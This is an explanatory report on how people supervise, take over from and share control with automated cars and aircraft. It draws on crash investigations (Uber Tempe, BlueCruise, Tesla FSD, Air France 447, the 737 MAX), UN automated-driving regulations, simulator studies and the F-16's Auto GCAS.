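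The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds from disconnection to impact, far longer than any takeover time in the road experiments, and the failure was not silent. But the pilots did not understand the situation and lacked practice in handling it. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. Bainbridge had predicted something very close to this 26 years earlier.

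The aircraft's design made their job harder. When the speed readings failed, the flight-control computers switched to a mode without the usual stall protection, so a normally safe habit became dangerous. The stall warning also stopped when the measured speed dropped too low for the computers to treat as valid, so for a time lowering the nose, the correct action, set the alarm off again. Better manual skills might have saved the flight, but lost skill alone doesn't explain the accident.

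### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

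| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The driver looked down, away from the road |
| 5.6 s | Radar detected Herzberg, with the car at 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The software classed her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | The software recognised the danger, but a built-in delay held back braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The driver looked up |
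| 0.2 s | An alert sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 s | The driver took the steering wheel |
| 0 s | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Uber had added the delay to avoid needless hard braking, and it relied on the driver to respond during that second. The alert came far too late for anyone to use, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

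The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, so nobody else was there to notice that she had looked away. Even a paid test driver who knew that the software was unproven stopped watching it.

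### Hands-free driving into stationary cars

Two later crashes in the United States involved ordinary owners. The NTSB investigated them together in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged hit a stationary vehicle at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the collision.

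In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone hit a Honda and killed its driver. The Ford's driver had been using the infotainment screen. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford killed two people while travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. That driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using her phone, so automation was only one of several causes.

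Both crashes happened in the dark. Moments before each one, the car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary vehicle, much as the lead vehicle did on Victor and colleagues' test track. The NTSB found that both Ford drivers had enough opportunity to see the hazard and start to avoid it, and that both had relied too heavily on the automation.

### The Tesla investigations

The investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust also centers on what the supervisor could know. Its main file is NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated and warn the driver.

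NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA plans to examine six further incidents. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

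In its follow-up letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA raises the possibility that the drivers did not know the software was impaired, or did not know that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA also asks how long before each crash the last visibility alert came. Until it publishes those intervals, outsiders can't work out how many of the alerts came early enough for a quick driver to use.

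An engineering analysis can end with NHTSA closing the case or with a recall, according to Land Line, and is not a finding of fault. In 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations with FSD engaged, mostly at junctions.

Less is known about two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes. At about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025, a Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a lorry hit it from behind and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver died. The police could not explain why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using FSD/Autopilot* matched the crash to one of Tesla's filings with NHTSA by place, time and model. The filing lists the car's speed as 0 mph and the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes where the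 cars stopped dead* (Popa, 2026) describes the second crash. Just after 3 am on 31 October, a pickup truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver died.

Electrek suggests "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but says the driver may also have fallen ill while the system was controlling the car. Tesla has redacted its account of what happened. If the software stopped the cars, the drivers should have accelerated or pulled over before traffic reached them, but the filings don't show how long they had. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings show* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further cases matched to redacted records. A system that was on shortly before a crash did not necessarily cause it.

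### How much do reminders help?

Carmakers usually monitor drivers to deal with inattentive supervision. Older systems check for hands on the wheel, while newer ones use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. Both warn the driver when attention seems to lapse, and some then slow the car or lock the driver out of the automated system.

Drivers do respond to these warnings. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 14 people new to such systems drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. With Autopilot on, they covered more than 19,300 km and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every 5 km (Malay Mail, 2024). They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. Teslarati reports that first warnings rose by 26% over the month, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%.

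Fewer escalations mean fewer long lapses, which is a gain. But the drivers had also learned how much they could do before the car warned them. As the weeks passed, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of a warning, and they let go again sooner after it stopped.

IIHS researchers saw similar habits among Volvo drivers. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Volvo's Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, though the pattern varied between groups. One group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using Pilot Assist, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Both studies were far too small to measure an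 effect on crashes.

The rules for eye monitoring leave gaps too. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers new Level 2 systems in many countries, the car must warn a driver who looks away for more than five seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. The simulated car in Nkusi and colleagues' experiment cancelled this warning once the driver had looked back at the road for 0.2 seconds, as the regulation allows. In the San Antonio crash, brief glances at the road also reset the timer in the Ford's monitor, so the driver could look away repeatedly. In Philadelphia, the monitor could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it.

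The NTSB wants NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances over a longer period and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. Adding up glances would close the gap in San Antonio. But the Munich simulator already did this, warning drivers who had looked away for 10 seconds out of any 30, and drivers still responded poorly to silent failures. In Victor and colleagues' study, some drivers crashed while looking at the road. Monitoring can get drivers to look back at the road, but it can't detect whether they understand that the car is about to hit something.

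Changing what drivers do while they supervise may help more. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers used to systems that share the steering said they were more willing to take an active part in difficult situations than drivers whose systems switch off at a touch of the wheel. Such statements are weaker evidence than behaviour in an emergency, but they fit the finding that steering helps people follow the road. Joost de Winter and others at Delft University of Technology tested the reverse arrangement in a simulator with 91 people. The person drives, and the software takes over only when an eye tracker detects distraction. The software therefore does the constant monitoring, which people find boring.

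### What crash reports leave out

Crash reports show how supervision can fail, but they can't show how often it does. For that, one would also need to know how often people succeed. If drivers faced a set of dangerous machine errors, the share they failed to correct would be

failed rescues ÷ (failed rescues + successful rescues).

Nine crashes would mean that drivers failed 9% of the time if they had also made 91 successful rescues, but only 0.1% of the time if they had made 8,991. Successful rescues seldom appear in any public record because no one has to report them. Wang and Zhou's collection fills part of the gap, but many of its takeovers probably prevented nothing worse than an uncomfortable moment. To identify the real rescues, researchers would have to estimate what each car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

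The count of crashes is also incomplete. The NTSB found that Ford's cars did not send the company direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, and that NHTSA's database probably misses some Level 2 crashes. Tesla told NHTSA about limits in its own data, which the agency thought could have led to under-reporting. A manufacturer that collects more data from its cars may therefore appear to have more crashes only because it learns of more of them.

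Comparing Level 2 with manual driving also requires the miles driven in each mode. The letter of 2 July includes a request for Tesla's monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model since July 2024. These figures would still need to be matched by road, weather and time of day, because drivers tend to switch on automation where driving is easy. A fair comparison would also count the crashes that the software prevented while the driver was looking elsewhere, but these leave little trace, as do the crashes that drivers prevent by intervening.

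## Can control be handed back to the person safely?

At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat can stop watching the road, which is the duty people perform worst, and the car alerts them when they need to take over. Safety depends less on how fast people react than on how early the software detects a problem and what the car does if nobody responds.

### From the alert to the stop

UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for Level 3 driving on motorways in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it. Its first version took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023.

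Suppose a car is doing 95 km/h while the person behind the wheel watches a film. The software compares the car's position with its map, finds that its operational design domain ends at a junction ahead, and issues a takeover request. Within four seconds it has to make the warning stronger and add something the driver can feel, such as a tug on the seat belt. Meanwhile it keeps driving. It may slow down, but it shouldn't stop yet unless the traffic requires it.

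If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the software checks that they are paying attention to the road before it switches off. If they do nothing, the car begins stopping by itself, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the takeover request began. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down, usually at no more than 4 m/s², about half the rate of hard braking. The driver can still take over until the car has stopped.

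Even before any takeover request, the driver has to stay awake and in the seat with the belt fastened. The software checks for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two kinds in the last 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. A driver who dozes off should trigger this sequence before the car needs help with anything on the road.

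Most people need less than ten seconds to touch the controls. The curve used earlier for young drivers in dense traffic predicts that about one in ninety will still be unresponsive after seven seconds, and about one in 2,800 after ten. The far end of such a curve is mostly guesswork, and it describes alert volunteers, not someone who has had a stroke. But a few extra seconds clearly give many slow responders time to react. A startled driver who steers firmly at once switches the software off with most of the ten seconds unused.

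A car travels a long way during a handover. The figures below assume that it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Speed at the request | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | About 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | About 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | About 525 m |

### A junction, a blocked sensor and an unseen lorry

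Regulation 157 requires the car to ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before a planned limit, such as the end of the approved road. At 130 km/h, the car must ask at least half a kilometre ahead. That is a long way for a car's sensors, so the software relies on its map. The map also lets the car give far more notice than the minimum. If the car asks a minute before the exit, the driver can safely spend 20 seconds putting away a laptop.

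A sensor fault comes with no such notice. If mud covers the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, the ten seconds start only when the software detects the blockage. At 130 km/h the car then has to drive another 361 metres with its remaining sensors, which it can do only if the manufacturer has fitted overlapping sensors and backup brakes and steering. If the fault is severe, the regulation lets the car begin stopping immediately. It may already be braking in the middle lane when the driver looks up, about nine seconds from standstill.

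Neither sequence begins if the software doesn't detect the problem. If it misclassifies a stationary lorry as an overhead sign, it issues no request and drives on. A Level 2 driver should at least be watching when this happens, but a Level 3 driver may be reading, as Level 3 permits, so there may be nobody to notice the failure.

Whether the software detects its own limits matters more than how fast drivers react, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a fleet reaches the limits of its software 10,000 times, and in all but 20 cases the software detects this and asks the driver to take over. If one driver in a hundred ignores the request, about 100 cars stop by themselves, and if one stop in fifty ends in a crash, there are two crashes. If half of the 20 undetected cases end in a crash, there are ten more. Drivers who responded to every request would prevent only the first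 two.

### The global rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle standards, WP.29, adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules cover Level 3 and above and require manufacturers to show, with documented evidence that authorities can review, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules with much the same technical content but different legal force.

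One version is a global technical regulation, listed as No. 26 by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. It is a template for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, and has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory should start its own process for adopting the regulation, or give written reasons if it finds it can't.

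The other version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. It will bind the countries that apply it, which are likely to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The notice is the legal document, so the end of January 2027 is the realistic date.

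The new rules separate systems that need a fallback user from those that don't. AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, outlines the requirements for systems that need one in *The UN GTR for ADS*. The system must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control, partly to prevent mode confusion. If no one is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition," the new rules' term for what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition.

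Safety depends a good deal on where the car stops. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, but it may end up in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. The two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes, whatever made them stop, show how quickly other traffic can hit a stationary car and cause a fatal crash.

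According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the experts had not fully explored how cars with and without a fallback user should differ in reaching a stop, and preparatory talks ended with a recommendation to leave the explanation out for now. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the reporting rules, points out that manufacturers would have to report a car that fails to reach a stop when it needs to, but not one that stops somewhere unsafe or gets into a conflict with other traffic on the way. If the final text keeps that gap, regulators could see an excellent record of successful stops without knowing how many were unsafe.

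### Swapping the wheel or sharing it

A Level 3 handover is traded control, in which either the software or the person steers. This makes it clear who is steering, but the change is abrupt. The driver takes over at a speed and steering angle they did not choose and may not have felt.

In haptic shared control, the software and the driver both act on the steering wheel at the same time, so the driver can resist a turn before the car has moved far. However, the two can push against each other, and the driver needs to keep their hands on the wheel. Shared control therefore can't help someone who is reading, though a car could use it to return steering to the driver gradually during the last seconds of a handover.

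The Delft simulator study introduced earlier compared the two directly. George and colleagues gave 24 drivers, aged 23 to 36, a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel with a motor that could push back. Each run covered 1.4 kilometres and lasted about 103 seconds. The drivers overtook nine slower vehicles, including motorcycles, by swerving into the opposite lane while five other vehicles came towards them. They drove one run by hand, then eight with automation, four in each mode, in random order.

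In each automated run, the software failed to avoid one of two motorcyclists. The researchers varied that motorcyclist's position, so drivers couldn't learn where the failure would come. After each run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, about, for example, whether they had enough control, whether the car understood them and whether they felt responsible. At the end they described good and bad moments in their own words.

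Under shared control, drivers reacted to the failure faster, by 1.33 standard deviations. They also took over more often (by 1.37), and their strongest push on the wheel was weaker (by 0.57). The shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist was longer, but only by 0.35. The researchers found no clear difference in how much the driver and software steered against each other, how smoothly the car moved or how far it strayed from the software's path.

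Part of shared control's advantage in reaction time and takeovers, the two largest differences, may come from how the researchers defined these measures. They timed each reaction from the start of the software's swerve to the driver's first detectable response, which was when the driver's force began to oppose the software's in shared control, but when the software lost its authority in traded control. They also counted takeovers differently in the two modes. Time to collision had the same definition in both, so its smaller improvement is better evidence that shared control left drivers with a wider margin.

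The drivers also rated shared control higher for control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. Drivers felt about equally responsible in both modes. Some said they felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a movement, and others when their hands were off it. Several complained about the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover, a complaint that also applies to Level 3.

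George and colleagues predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, but their results supported only one. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. The software was following a recorded path and had no understanding of the driver, so a light touch on the wheel was enough to make drivers feel understood. Contrary to another prediction, drivers who reacted later reported feeling more in control, perhaps because they had to make a bigger correction and noticed its effect. A driver's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence that they could prevent a crash.

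The paper lists many limits besides the small academic sample and the fixed speed. The runs were too short for habits to form, and both modes were simple versions without alerts. The drivers were supervising and expected errors, so the experiment also doesn't test whether someone absorbed in a film can take back control of the car. The software was always the one that made the error, and the paper leaves to later research the opposite case, in which the software detects a danger that the driver has missed.

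### What happened to the Level 3 cars

A few manufacturers built handover into cars for private buyers. Most of those systems have since disappeared or never reached customers.

| System | Where it could drive itself | Outcome | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | Approved motorways, up to 60 km/h and later 95 km/h | Left out of the revised S-Class and EQS in 2026 | Weak demand, high production cost |
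| Mercedes Drive Pilot, United States | Some highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, up to 40 mph | Left out of the revised S-Class | Cost, little benefit to customers |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | German motorways, up to 60 km/h | BMW planned to drop it | High cost, few chances to use it |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | Planned for up to 60 km/h | Shelved in 2025 before launch | Cost, technical difficulty, doubtful demand |

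Mercedes was the first to meet the international requirements, in December 2021, and sold Drive Pilot in Germany from May 2022. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, has since conceded that the system came too early and offered customers too little benefit in the narrow conditions where it worked, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. American buyers paid for the hardware and then $2,500 a year to use it. Mercedes also had a supply problem, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, because it ended its contract with Luminar, which made the car's lidar and later declared bankruptcy.

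None of this shows that people failed to take over. Judging the handovers would require data on how many requests the cars issued, how many drivers missed them and what happened next. Handovers from a system that follows dense traffic at 60 km/h would also be weak evidence about handovers at 130 km/h, because a car at 60 needs well under half the distance to warn the driver and stop.

Handover may still have contributed indirectly to the commercial failure. A car that must drive on for ten seconds after a fault needs spare sensors, brakes and steering, which cost money. Low speeds make the warning and the stop easier to guarantee, but they confine the system to traffic jams. The explanation is least likely to be purely commercial for the Stellantis system, because the reported reasons included technical difficulty, though not handover in particular.

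According to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 only for the time being. Mercedes is working on a successor, MB.Drive Pilot, for speeds up to 130 km/h and a wider range of weather. Auto.cz reports that Burzer spoke in October of launching it in the coming years but gave no date. General Motors has announced a system that lets drivers look away on motorways from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ.

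China is moving cautiously in the other direction. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models, a Changan for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and an Arcfox for motorways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. The approvals covered trials by named companies on set stretches of road, not sales to private owners. Volkswagen's trials in Hefei are also a step before sales. According to a January 2026 UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative said that China's regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

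### More time, constant watching or no rescue

Liang and colleagues propose that the car give slower drivers more time. This works well before a motorway exit, where the software can start the request a minute early for someone who has reclined the seat. It helps much less after a fault, because the time then depends on how long the car can safely keep going. The software also has to predict the slowest responses, which are the hardest to predict.

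Slowing down is a simpler way to gain time. A car 600 metres from the end of its domain at 130 km/h has 16.6 seconds left. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², to 80 km/h, it has nearly 25 seconds, regardless of how quickly its driver reacts. The drawback is that the car may then be slower than the traffic around it, so this suits the right-hand lane in light traffic better than the middle lane in heavy traffic.

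Mercedes has chosen constant supervision for now. Its MB.Drive Assist Pro handles city streets, junctions and traffic lights as well as motorways, but the driver must watch throughout. German customers should be able to order it in the first half of 2027. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers such systems, the driver remains responsible for the driving at all times. This avoids the risk of a failed formal handover, but the driver is again expected to catch silent failures, which people do worse as the software improves. The Delft results suggest that shared steering might keep drivers more involved, though it would take months of ordinary driving to find out whether the effect lasts.

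The remaining option is a Level 4 car, which never needs a person to take over. Burzer expects Mercedes to sell such cars to private buyers only after 2030. Removing the handover does not solve the hardest problem, because these cars must still stop somewhere safe when something fails, and they can still fail without detecting it.

A good Level 3 car already needs much of the same equipment, because it must be able to stop safely with an unconscious driver. If the driver misses a request to take over, the result is a delay and perhaps a frightening stop on the shoulder. Handing control back is therefore reasonably safe, provided that the software makes the request when it should. A car that can only stop in its lane still relies on the driver for safety, even though the manufacturer has told the driver to stop watching, and a missed request may leave the driver stopped in front of oncoming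 lorries.

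## Who should prevail when person and machine disagree?

A handover is meant to end with either the person or the software in control. Disagreements are harder to handle when both are acting at once and give opposing commands. A pilot may hold the stick back while software pushes the nose down, or a driver may floor the accelerator where the software would have slowed for a bend. There is no time to discuss the conflict as it happens, so designers must decide beforehand whose command the vehicle will follow.

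### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is that the person always prevails. Most cars with driver assistance nearly follow this rule, since a firm push on the wheel or a pedal overrides the software. The rule helps when the software makes an error it can't detect, provided the person meets the timing condition. But it gives a drunk, panicking or unconscious person the same power as an alert one.

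The opposite rule is that the machine always prevails. For example, passengers can't make a modern lift travel with its doors open. The rule protects people from their own mistakes but leaves them helpless if a sensor wrongly registers the doors as shut.

Authority can also depend on the situation and the time left. Garmin's Autoland, which can land a light aircraft by itself, follows this third rule. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure, which can make pilots pass out within minutes or less. Autoland engaged automatically. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were still conscious, but they chose to leave the system on, and it landed the aircraft at an airport in Colorado. AIN (2026) reports that this was Autoland's first activation in service. The software took over because the pilots might have been incapacitated. Proof that they were was not required,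 because pilots who were well could take back control.

### Airbus and Boeing

Airliner manufacturers have disagreed about these rules for decades. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has passed the pilot's stick movements through computers that enforce hard limits. In normal operation the aircraft won't bank beyond 67 degrees, pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity with the flaps up, or slow into a stall, however far the pilot moves the stick.

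Boeing's 777, in service since 1995, also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but the pilot can exceed their limits by applying enough force. If the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, and if the aircraft gets too slow, the control column becomes harder to pull.

Suppose a mountain appears out of the cloud ahead. The Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and hold it there, and the computers will find the steepest climb that doesn't stall the aircraft. The Boeing pilot has to judge that limit by feel and may pull too far. But if the aircraft is diving fast and only a 4-g pull would miss the ground, the Boeing pilot can attempt it and risk bending the wings, while the Airbus computers will limit the pull to 2.5 g.

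The second case is rare, but it has happened. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell some 30,000 feet over the Pacific before its crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g. The aircraft was badly damaged, but everyone aboard survived. Supporters of pilot authority can point to the pull-out, while supporters of hard limits can reply that a limit on bank angle might have prevented the dive.

The two philosophies are closer in practice than they sound. Airbus's limits work only while the computers receive data that appears valid, which is why Air France 447 lost its stall protection when its speed probes iced over. Data can also appear valid but be wrong, as happened on a Lufthansa A321 in 2014, when two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air froze in the same position. The computers used the readings from the two that agreed and lowered the nose to prevent a stall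 that wasn't happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent, and he had to keep pulling on the stick until the crew switched off some of the faulty data. An Airbus crew can therefore overrule the limits, but only if they know which computers to disable.

Comparing the two companies' accident records can't show which philosophy is safer, because their fleets also differ in age, routes and pilot training.

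### How a fighter rescues its pilot

Fighter pilots fly low, turn hard enough to black out and sometimes lose track of which way is up. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) counts 34 accidents between 1992 and 2004 in which a US Air Force F-16 under control flew into the ground, killing 24 people. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a Pentagon analysis that found the rate of these accidents had not changed despite a series of ground-warning systems. A warning cannot help an unconscious pilot, and a disoriented pilot may respond by pulling the wrong way.

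The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, flies the escape itself. It works like this:

1. Navigation sensors place the aircraft over a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery, given its present speed and attitude.
3. It compares that path with the height of the ground nearby, with a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the prediction.
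4. As long as the recovery would clear the ground, the software leaves the pilot alone.
5. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
6. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the software returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can cancel the recovery at any point, according to Fabara.

The fourth step took the most research. A system that intervenes too early will interfere with low-level flying, and pilots will switch it off. To find out how late it should intervene, test pilots flew at the ground in various conditions, pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rated how anxious they felt. Niedober and colleagues report that the results fitted a simple rule, that a recovery is acceptable if it begins no more than 1.5 seconds before the point where even a hard pull would only just miss the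 ground. Aviation Today (2018) describes the same 1.5 seconds as the last moment at which an alert pilot could prevent the crash. The flight tests support a slightly different reading, that an alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so one who hasn't is probably in trouble.

One rescue shows how much height an aircraft can lose before it recovers from a dive. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a student who blacked out in a hard turn at up to 8.4 g. His F-16 fell from 17,000 feet in full afterburner while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system took over at about 8,700 feet, with the nose 55 degrees down and the speed around 650 knots. At that angle and speed, an aircraft loses roughly 900 feet a second, or about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. A rough calculation suggests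 that the 5-g pull itself would take another 3,800 feet. The student came round during the recovery and pulled harder, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

It was harder to settle how much the pilot should be able to interfere. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an account of 1998 test flights on an F-16 enthusiasts' site, explains that the first design let the pilot override the autopilot freely. Then the testers found that nudging the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. They locked out roll and yaw commands during a recovery so that a startled pilot couldn't spoil it by accident. Pilots could still pull harder, and if they judged the recovery mistaken, they could cancel it with a switch on the stick or a 19-pound push.

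The designers also ranked avoiding the ground third among their aims, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that doing no harm includes not injuring the pilot, breaking the aircraft or sending it out of control during a recovery. It also means that the system should sometimes do nothing. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the system switches itself off if it can't verify the sensors that report the aircraft's attitude, because a recovery based on a false reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

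In December 2026 the head of the Israeli branch of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, gave the latest count, saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US government's figure, on an undated page, is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft (Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Lockheed Martin's number may be out of date, since its web page gives the same one and still describes the system's arrival on the F-35 in 2019 as a plan. The rescues are convincing under either count, because in cases like the student's it is hard to see what else would have saved the pilot. Israel has ordered the system for its F-16s, and the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S.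 Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026).

Airliners have no equivalent, and in 2018 Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no plans for one. Ten years earlier, Don Bateman, the engineer behind the standard ground-proximity warning, had considered an automatic pull-up for airliners that would have waited six to nine seconds or longer after the "pull up" alarm before acting. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that he thought it would have to be more reliable than any existing cockpit warning, and that pilots would be right to distrust it as long as it needed an off switch. Pilots who work with such systems can be less wary. In Niedober and colleagues' research, 65% of the test pilots and 80% of 15 engineers preferred a ground-avoidance system that does the whole job and then informs the human of what it did.

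### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's best-known failure of pilot authority involved the 737 MAX, whose pilots were supposed to prevail over its automation. The aircraft has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at steep angles to the oncoming air. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle.

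Each MCAS activation relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft carried two. On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it with a thumb switch. A few seconds after he let go, MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

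The crew could override MCAS by repeatedly correcting with the thumb switch, or by using a pair of switches between the seats to turn off the electric motor that moves the tail. On the same aircraft's previous flight, with the same fault, a crew helped by an off-duty pilot had turned off the motor and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew of flight 610 had to work out what was wrong while alarms sounded and the controls resisted their inputs. Pulling back on the column, which on older 737s interrupts an automatic nose-down movement of the tail, did not stop MCAS.

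On 10 March 2019 the same kind of fault struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By then Boeing had told airlines about the switches, and the crew used them. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they apparently couldn't turn the tail back by hand with the backup wheel. Electric power to the tail came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The pilots had authority throughout, but because of the design they lacked the knowledge and time to use it.

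MCAS and Auto GCAS both move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot. Auto GCAS acts once, at the last moment, and switches itself off when its data look unreliable. The original MCAS could act on a false reading from one sensor and start again after every correction. In the version that regulators approved in 2020, MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the wing meets the air at a steep angle, and never moves the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

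### Überlingen

In each 737 MAX accident, a single crew struggled with a single machine. When two vehicles have to avoid each other, the outcome also depends on whether both crews follow the same rule.

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects other aircraft from their radio transponders. It first issues a traffic advisory to alert the pilots to a nearby aircraft and then, if the danger grows, a resolution advisory (Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level*). The resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend, and the systems in the two aircraft coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

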